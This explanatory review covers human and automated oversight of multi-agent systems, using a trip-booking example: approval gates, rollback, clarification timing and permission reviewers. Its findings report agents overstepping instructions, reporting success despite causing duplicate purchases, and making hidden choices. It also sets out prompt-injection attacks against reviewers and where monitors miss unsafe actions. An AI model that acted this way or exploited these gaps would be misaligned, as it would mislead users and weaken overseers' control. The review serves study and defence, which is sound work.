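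Waiting for the user also has risks. The fare may rise from €600 to €640 overnight, so the user can approve a maximum price rather than one exact fare. The agents also need instructions for when the user doesn't answer. The hotel agent should record the cancellation deadline and cancel shortly before it, unless the user has decided to keep the room. Holds that expire automatically protect the user even if the agent has crashed, but Mraz and colleagues note that short expiry times can also end legitimate work that takes a long time.

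#### Messages and disclosures

The first step that can't be undone may come well before any payment. If the hotel agent mentions the user's disability while reserving a room, cancelling the reservation doesn't undo the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi put intended disclosures to outsiders in their least reversible class, even when the sender can delete the stored message. The agent should therefore leave such details out of the first reservation or ask the user before sending them.

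The system can hold many messages until the steps they depend on are done. Nobody needs the itinerary email, for example, before the flight is booked. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because the workflows behind them later failed or changed course. A saga, which can only react after an action has happened, let 400 through. Atomix, which holds irreversible actions until the rest of the job has settled, let none through, and neither did try-confirm-cancel. Atomix's protection depends on actions being classified correctly, though. When the researchers deliberately labelled email as reversible, it let 300 through.

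### When a timeout hides a purchase

Suppose the flight agent orders the ticket and the connection drops before the airline answers. The airline may never have received the order, may still be processing it, or may have issued the ticket but failed to get its reply through. The agent can't tell which. If it orders again, the user may pay for two non-refundable tickets, and if it gives up, the user may have no ticket, or one that neither the user nor the agent knows about.

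An agent can reduce the risk of double booking by looking up existing bookings before it tries again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this precaution in 25,930 runs on simulated services, comparing each result with a hidden record of what had happened. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing, they sent the request again, and both went through. GPT-6 Astra did best in this situation but still duplicated the action in 25% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the agent saw no error, and the duplication rate was 74%.

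Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. If the first order was lost, the agent can get a ticket only by ordering again. But when it decides whether to reorder, it has the same evidence as it would if the order were just slow, so it would reorder in that case too and end up with two tickets. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest time an order can take. In runs where the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right result 84% of the time.

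The better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent attaches to an order and reuses if it resends the order. The supplier carries out only one order per key. When every simulated service accepted keys, Li's duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and none of the 432 repeated requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out or changed the key. It is therefore safer for ordinary software to create and attach the key than to rely on the model to do so.

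A key does nothing if the supplier ignores it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave two small language models a set of office tasks and cut off the reply after an action had succeeded. Of the subscription renewals that the models could otherwise handle, 40% ended correctly with simple retries and all did with keys. But across all the tasks, keys reduced the share of runs with duplicates only from 53% to 45%, because half of the services had no protection against repeats. The models are far weaker than current ones, so the overall rates are a poor guide to how a new travel agent would perform, but even a stronger model can't add this protection to an airline's booking system that lacks it.

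If the airline accepts no keys, the flight agent should look for the booking and, if it finds none, ask a person before ordering again. Li found that agents duplicated actions less often when they had no way to check (13%) than when they had one (about 30%), because without a check they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could find out what had happened. The final report to the user isn't enough to catch a duplicate, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had caused one. An unjustified retry may not cause a duplicate, but *RetryBench* (2026) still counts it as an error.

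A workflow that restarts after waiting for approval can also repeat a payment, a problem for the later section on pauses.

### Compensation needs permission and can fail

Cancelling a booking is a new action with its own permissions and ways of failing, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats it that way. If the request to cancel the car times out, the user may or may not still have a car, so the car agent can't mark the cancellation as done.

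The user may have allowed the car agent to spend €120 on a rental but said nothing about cancellation fees. If the flight booking then fails at 3 a.m., the agent has no authority to pay €25 to cancel the car, and by morning the fee may be higher. The user can avoid this by including wording such as "cancel the car for up to €25 if the flight can't be booked" in the original mandate. The permission must also last long enough for the agent to use it.

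The user should know in advance what an undo button can do. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a preview that shows which completed steps the system would reverse and marks those it can't. For the trip, the preview would list the hotel and car bookings as cancellable and the €600 as unrecoverable.

### Recovery systems for agents

Few research systems offer a way to undo what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found that 27 offer any rollback mechanism. That count includes systems that only correct an agent's memory or undo part of an internal workflow, so even fewer can reverse effects in the outside world. The survey covers research, so it doesn't show how many commercial booking agents can cancel what they book.

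*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery layer that developers can add to an existing agent. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then searches for an alternative. If that fails, it runs compensating actions for the earlier calls in reverse order, then reports to the agent what happened. Developers can declare that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight", or have a language model guess such pairs.

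On simulated airline customer-service tasks, agents with RAC succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the same kind of agent without it. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, then cancel the first two bookings when the third failed. The agent with RAC did this in two of three runs. An ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, the agent with RAC also failed all three. Three runs are too few to show which model is better, but they show that the recovery layer isn't reliable yet.

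If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which would be dangerous for the example trip. Perera and colleagues chose this default because harmless actions such as printing text have no compensation, and stopping for each one would make the system unusable. But a non-refundable flight has none either, because it can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme classes an unknown tool as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but wouldn't treat a €600 ticket as harmless. RAC also rolls back everything when it can't recover, so the user could lose a hotel room they still wanted because no rental car was available.

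The recovery code should run outside the agent it protects. Heisterberg and colleagues tested a trip-booking program on simulated services by making each service fail in turn and by crashing the program during a call. When the code for cancelling bookings was part of the program, a crash prevented it from cancelling anything. Their separate recovery system kept its own log, cancelled the bookings after every failure and held the confirmation email until the end. It added about a thousandth of a second per call.

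Recovery may not need elaborate reasoning either. Zhu and colleagues compared fixed rules with a planner that looked several steps ahead, on 37 simulated cases with uncertain outcomes. Each safely completed 28, but the planner needed about 9.5 seconds of computing in total and the fixed rules less than 0.2. In a separate test, two small language models chose the recovery actions while a program blocked unsafe ones. The models completed 9 of 58 cases when they saw only the evidence and 30 when they also saw the planner's advice. Without the advice, they made 317 unsafe proposals, and the program blocked them all. Both tests supplied a full list of possible outcomes, which no airline provides, and the fixed rules still handed six of the 37 cases to a person because they couldn't establish a safe way to finish.

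## When to ask the user, and for what kind of answer

The approval gate before the flight purchase protects the €600, but by then the agents have searched, compared and reserved. If they misunderstood the trip, the user can refuse the purchase, but the agents have to start again. Asking the user at the beginning would save that work, but the user would have no fares or hotels to judge yet.

The agents can turn to the user at four points.

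| Point | Errors the user can catch | Errors the user can't catch yet | Delay and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | Wrong city, dates or purpose, missing steps | Sold-out hotels, changed fares, mistakes in carrying out the plan | The whole job waits, but there is little to redo |
| Question midway | A wrong turn so far, a missing detail | Later mistakes | Part of the job waits, and work since the mistake may be wasted |
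| Approval just before the commit point | Wrong date, name or price, bookings that don't fit together | Mistakes made during or after the purchase | The fare may rise during the wait, and the agents may have to repeat searches and reservations |
| Review afterwards | Any error visible in the results, including duplicate bookings | None, but some are too late to undo | Nothing waits, but corrections cost cancellation fees or the whole €600 |

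### Approving a plan or a single step

A plan shows how the steps fit together, which a request to approve one step often doesn't. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, a user needs to see that the flight lands on the 13th to notice that a hotel booking from the 12th starts too early. Users also reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts, a difference the next section examines.

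People don't always read plans carefully, though. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before they start. Six skimmed the plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. That reasoning is sound when an agent adds a calendar entry, which the user can delete, but not when it buys a non-refundable ticket.

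A plan can also rest on an unstated assumption. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. A travel plan might assume that the user can drive a manual car. Felder and colleagues built a tool, Waypoint, that lists such assumptions and marks which ones have evidence behind them. Sixteen developers each planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with a coding agent's ordinary plan mode. With Waypoint, more of their requests concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They reported feeling more in control but took longer, and feeling in control doesn't prove that they caught more errors.

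Approving a plan doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it. Another practitioner saw an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of its work. So the user still needs to see the actual flight before the agents buy it.

### How often to check along the way

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often an agent should stop so the user can check its work. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks each: booking travel, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. The participants checked every step of the first task but checked the others only at the end.

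Seven of the eight participants disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. Checking everything was no better, and one participant would rather have done the whole job alone than review each of the agent's steps. Six said that even though they could take over at any time, they were still unsure when to check on the agent.

When the result was wrong, participants usually followed the same pattern, which Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They compared the result with what they wanted, checked the steps from the beginning to find the first error and told the agent how to fix it. The agent then repeated the work from that step. All 40 trials reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five trials, participants failed to identify an error. Two of these involved hotel bookings where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong,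 for example when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

#### The timing model

The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects m − i steps to find it, and the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps. The expected time from step i to the end is

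T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j. V(x) is the expected time from step x to the end if the later checks are in the best places. If each step is right with probability p, the chance of no error is p^(j − i), and the chance that the first error is at m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). In the full model, the probabilities and times can differ from step to step.

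There is always a check after the last step, so a program can start there and work backwards, finding the best place for the next check after each earlier step. In a five-step example, the steps succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and every activity takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best remaining checks come after steps 2, 3 and 5. The last two steps share a check because they are more reliable than the first two.

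We can apply the formula to the ten-step trip, assuming that each step is right 98% of the time and using the times from one of the paper's simulations: 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. If we leave out the time to explain corrections, a single check at the end takes an expected 26 seconds, and adding a check halfway raises this to 30. The formula favours the single check, which comes after the agents have bought the flight, because it includes only time and not the €600. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest studying compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

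#### The test with 48 people

The researchers then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played *Overcooked*, trying both schedules on each type of task. Tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each participant also had one trial without an error, so they couldn't assume there was always one to find.

Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. People spent more time confirming in total, but they saved even more time on diagnosis and repeated work. Each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end and two had no preference.

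Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. An early check on the dates will therefore probably save more work than another check just before the final report.

These results come from agents that made many mistakes. The researchers assumed that each step was right 87.5% to 93% of the time, so only about a third of whole tasks would succeed. In their simulation of a 16-step task, only the check at the end remained when accuracy was raised to 99% per step. With current agents, the time saved may be much smaller. The formula also assumes that a user who checks always notices an error, which wasn't true even in the first study. The 48 participants didn't try a simple alternative, such as one check at the start and one before the purchase.

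### What an answer is worth as work proceeds

A clarification gives the agent information it never had, whereas a check looks for mistakes in finished steps. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of a clarification depends on when it arrives. The study used 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, in more than 6,000 runs across four models, though not every model attempted every task. In some runs, the user sent the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions a fully informed agent would normally need. In others, the agent had it from the start or never received it.

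The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains code repair tasks.

| Missing information | Never given | Given at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Given from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
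| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On the short tool tasks, an answer about the goal was worth almost as much 10% of the way through as at the start, but had lost most of its value by 30%. In one example, the user wanted a spreadsheet in CSV format. The agents produced it when they were told early. When they were told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. The value of an answer about an input, a detail such as which database to use, fell more gradually, partly because agents could sometimes find the right database themselves.

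A late answer can be worse than no answer because the agent tries to apply it to work it has already done. In another task, agents learned halfway through writing a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. When they converted the figures they had already written, they sometimes introduced rounding errors or inconsistent formatting, which brought their scores below those of agents that were never told the rule.

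Gulati and colleagues conclude in their abstract that agents do worse with any clarification after the midpoint than if they never ask, but only some of their detailed results support this. The clearest support is the input row above, which shows 25% with a late answer and 33% with none, a difference of about two cases out of 28. On the code repairs, answers about goals, inputs and constraints beat no answer even when they came 90% of the way through the task. The safer conclusion is that early answers are generally better and late ones need care.

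A goal guides nearly every step of the agents' work, while a constraint rules out some results and may leave the rest untouched. If the agents think a business trip is a holiday, they may choose the wrong dates, the wrong part of town and a car nobody needs. If the hotel agent learns late that a room may cost at most €120 a night, it can change the hotel and keep the flight. But a constraint is easy to overlook, because nothing seems wrong until somebody compares the result with it. It also gets harder to satisfy as the agents buy things. If they learn after buying the flight that the whole trip must cost no more than €1,100, they have to save €70 on the hotel and the car. The coordinating agent should therefore ask about the purpose, dates and total budget before it assigns any work, but it can ask about breakfast later.

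We can't rely on the models to ask at the right time. In 300 further sessions, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking the user and told them that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three and may do better, but a fixed question at the start doesn't depend on the model detecting missing information.

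*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents on websites by adding to or changing the user's request midway, and found that even powerful models had difficulty handling these updates.

### Before the purchase and afterwards

Just before the commit point, the user can compare the real fare, dates and hotel. If the user rejects the flight because it leaves too early, the agents shouldn't have to plan the whole trip again. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) proposes resuming from the last state that passed its checks and whose approval still applies, which isn't always the last state saved. The agents could keep the hotel and car and search only for another flight. But if the new flight lands a day later, the user's approval of the hotel dates no longer applies.

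Review afterwards suits steps that are easy to correct, such as the calendar entry, or the hotel booking if the user checks it before free cancellation ends. The review should cover the choices the agents made as well as the bookings. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent never showed the user, along with the evidence for them. For this trip, an agent might have chosen a cheaper airport 60 kilometres from the city without telling the user. The user can't recover the €600 after discovering this, but can tell the agents not to do it again.

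### The answers a person can give

A yes-or-no answer leaves out much of what the user knows. Someone who rejects a flight may object to the price, the time or the airline, and the flight agent has to guess which unless the user gives a reason. The agents could accept at least five kinds of answer.

| Answer | Example | What the agents may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | "Book this flight" | Carry out that step as shown |
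| Reject, with a reason | "No, it leaves too early" | Search again for a later flight |
| Edit the plan | "Take the train instead of the car" | Revise the steps that depend on the change |
| Raise a limit | "Up to €640 for this flight" | Buy it if the fare stays within the new limit |
| Allow a class of actions for a time | "Change hotels for up to €30 extra until Friday" | Make such changes without asking again |

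Existing products offer some of these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs. The simplest offer only "allow" and "deny". LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit an action before approving it, and the coding agent Devin accepts comments on its plan. Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a developer request a simple confirmation or return control to a person who changes the details, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

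The most common design saves the user's answer, usually through an "always allow" button. Each click widens what the agent may do, and Wang, Li and Tian found only two products with any way to narrow those permissions. A permission with an expiry date and a price limit avoids much of this problem, because it expires even if the user forgets about it.

However, users may not want to decide much in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared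 with 18 for people who approved every action, but setting the rules took time, and their total time wasn't reliably shorter.

The group with rules also blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 60% for those who approved every action. Most of the unwanted actions went through because people approved them when asked. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't fully random. The classes were very broad. Allowing all spending is a much bigger decision than allowing a €30 hotel change, and people might commit more readily to the smaller one.

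### Questions from sub-agents

When a sub-agent is in doubt, the coordinating agent should normally be the one to ask the user. It has the user's original request, so it may already know the answer, and it can see when two sub-agents need the same information. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a system in which mine operators deal with only one agent, and each of its answers cites the calls to other agents that produced it. The travel user should similarly see which agent raised a question and why. If hidden text in a listing leads the hotel agent to ask for a passport number, the user then has a chance to notice that the request is suspicious.

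Sub-agents need rules for when to raise a question. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, list sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as possible triggers. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) adds repeated tool failures and stalled progress. In that system, one agent talks to the user on behalf of a worker agent. It delays the worker's next action during the conversation, then passes on a short instruction based on the reply. Shortening the reply can drop a condition, so that "up to €640 if it includes a suitcase" becomes "up to €640". The coordinating agent should pass on the user's exact words and record any limits separately.

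Several questions can then go to the user together:

1. Each sub-agent sends its question with the options, the choice it would make by default, the work that has to wait and the latest useful time for an answer.
2. The coordinating agent answers what it can from the user's request and merges duplicates.
3. It immediately asks anything that could change the goal or the dates, since the answer may make other questions unnecessary.
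4. It holds the remaining questions until the first deadline approaches or no sub-agent can continue, then asks them in one message.
5. It sends each answer to the sub-agents whose work depends on it.

Suppose the flight agent asks whether a 6:40 departure is acceptable, the hotel agent asks about breakfast and the car agent asks whether the user can drive a manual. If each interruption costs the user €0.80 worth of time and each question another €0.20 (both invented figures), three separate messages cost €3 and one combined message costs €1.40. The saving comes from interrupting the user less often, though the user still has to read every question.

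The coordinating agent has to allow time for a reply. If the airline's hold expires at 11:00, waiting until 10:58 to ask so that it can include a question about breakfast could lose the fare. The user must also be able to answer each question separately, because a single "approve all" button could let an unsuitable flight through along with a good hotel. If the user answers only the question about the flight, the flight agent can continue while the others wait or use defaults that stay within what the user has already allowed.

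## What human and automated reviewers catch

An approval request protects the user only if the user notices when something is wrong. Under the expected-cost rule, the gate before the €600 flight can save or lose money depending on how many wrong bookings the reviewer catches. Several 2026 studies measured how well people and automated reviewers catch problems. Automated reviewers are separate programs or models that allow or block a proposed action in place of a person.

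### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many similar requests for approval. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. Fatigue builds up over a session, but automation bias can affect even the first request because the user already expects the agent to be right.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests, and Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August 2026. Attentive users would also approve almost every request if almost all were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of single requests, which suggests that they look harder at plans. But part of that gap may be due to plans containing more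 to disagree with, and to users rejecting a plan simply because they would prefer a different one.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

Fatigue can't explain every miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks, so participants had to find it by reading or testing the code. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

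A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In interviews before the experiment, though, people described a similar pattern: they checked an AI system closely at first, then relaxed once it had done a good job.

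### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In the test mentioned earlier, published in August 2026, Anthropic compared human reviewers with auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only the text had changed, so approving the request did no harm.

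The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' misses, since even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0%, for auto mode alone, to 89.6%. The testers caught just six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, well below their average. A person who reviews after an automated check should look at something the software can't judge, such as whether the user wants to leave at 6:40.

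Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded them on the harm scale described earlier. Serious harm (a score of 7 or more out of 10) occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Looking only at flagged sessions could also distort the result. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes.

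The experiment has limits. Anthropic was testing a product it sells. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. A dangerous command in a coding session is also different from a plausible ticket for the wrong month. A traveller may find the ticket easier to judge because they know when they want to travel, or harder because nothing about it looks dangerous.

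### Purchases and other everyday tasks

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. In one task, participants chose transport for a trip while the agent inflated a competitor's price to favour one vendor. Across all nine tasks, participants who saw a single warning at the start noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output raised it to 25%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the gains from the stronger warnings are uncertain.

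People do better at resisting manipulative websites. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for such designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often did so by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which avoids a bad purchase but leaves the user without what they wanted. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed too quickly. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many participants also missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

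The catch rate varies too much between studies for a designer to assume it is always 13.6%. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the unwanted ones, perhaps because ordinary users understand actions such as spending money or deleting things. Someone spending €600 of their own money might do even better, but neither Anthropic's testers nor Li and colleagues' participants had their own money at stake.

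### When a permitted step completes a forbidden sequence

Some violations are hard to catch because nothing in the approval request reveals them. Suppose the user tells the agents to email the itinerary to a colleague named Anna but keep the user's passport number private. The calendar agent builds the itinerary from the booking confirmations, including one from the airline that contains the passport number. The agent then asks, "Send itinerary.pdf to Anna?" The user has already permitted the email and the recipient, and the file name looks harmless. To spot the problem, the user would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

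*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026) tests which approval screens help people catch cumulative violations, where an action is permitted on its own but breaks a restriction when combined with earlier steps. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 12 decisions each, or 960 in total. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Some of these violations were visible in the request, and others depended on earlier steps.

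| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

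In the trip example, the statement might read, "This file was made from the airline's confirmation, which contains your passport number." It connects facts that a reader would otherwise have to piece together from the full log, without recommending whether to approve.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The statement was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, from 39 of 120 to 29 of 120. After adjustment for the task, participant and scenario, the estimated drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. The statement probably helps, but it may make no difference. It didn't help with violations that depended on a link across several steps, where each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

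The fuller screens take more time and effort, and people who used them approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Violations are also much rarer than one in two in real use, so people may pay less attention. IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear instead of showing long logs. The combined statement is a reasonable way to do this without hiding important facts. Reading for half a minute is sensible before buying a €600 ticket, but few users would do it before every calendar entry.

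#### Letting software block the sequence

Software has to produce these statements, and the same software can block actions without asking anyone. The researchers' program records which files and data each new file came from and checks that record against the user's restrictions. In 120 runs that contained an attack, one small model carried out a forbidden action 52 times (43.3%) without the program and 6 times (5.0%) with it. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

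The program depends on complete records. When some were missing and it blocked everything it was unsure about, the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%. Records for the trip could also be incomplete, because an airline or hotel that runs its own agent may not share them. The paper suggests sending uncertain cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing. The user could then check the itinerary for the passport number before sending it.

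### How an automated reviewer decides

According to Anthropic, an agent in auto mode can read files and edit those inside its project without review. An AI model reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into approving something. Leaving out tool results keeps prompt injections away from the reviewer, though it also hides some facts the reviewer may need.

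A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

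In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some code doesn't necessarily permit the agent to overwrite its history. In the trip example, a reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the hotel" as permission to cancel the room after the free cancellation period.

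Reviewers can also miss errors made when one agent hands a task to another. If the coordinating agent wrongly tells the flight agent to buy a €900 ticket, the purchase looks authorised to a reviewer that sees only the flight agent's instructions. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the coordinating agent assigns it, reviews the sub-agent's actions, and examines its history when it reports back. This last check can only add a warning, and the airline may already have the money by then, so protecting the user requires a check before the purchase.

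When auto mode blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person. Automated review can therefore take up little of the user's attention. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer in another coding product. That reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at least once.

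### Outside tests of automated reviewers

Working with Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research created synthetic attacks against auto mode. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the reviewer to known attacks.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran a prompt injection test for Anthropic in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the reviewer had very little left to catch. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of a reviewer's value. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

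Auto mode did much worse on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that had a clear goal but left the permitted scope unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. Of all the actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits that the reviewer never examined. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did examine and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

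Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why reviewers fail on such tasks. They ran the same 128 tasks, along with others, in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. For 132 of these 143 actions, the rule they broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked for old files to be deleted without saying to delete only their own.

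The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, rules stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rules reduced both kinds of error, while switching to a stronger model gave no consistent improvement. When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with the rules stated, they no longer proposed any actions outside the permitted scope. However, the added rules came from the test's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions rarely are.

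Some errors remained even with clear rules. Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them anyway. Other reviewers lacked the facts they needed. A command to cancel job 4821 doesn't show whose job it is, so the reviewer has to see the earlier search results to find out. In a test across several models with clear rules, adding those results reduced misses on such cancellations from 60% to 4%. A reviewer checking a request to cancel a hotel booking should likewise see whose booking it is and what the cancellation costs.

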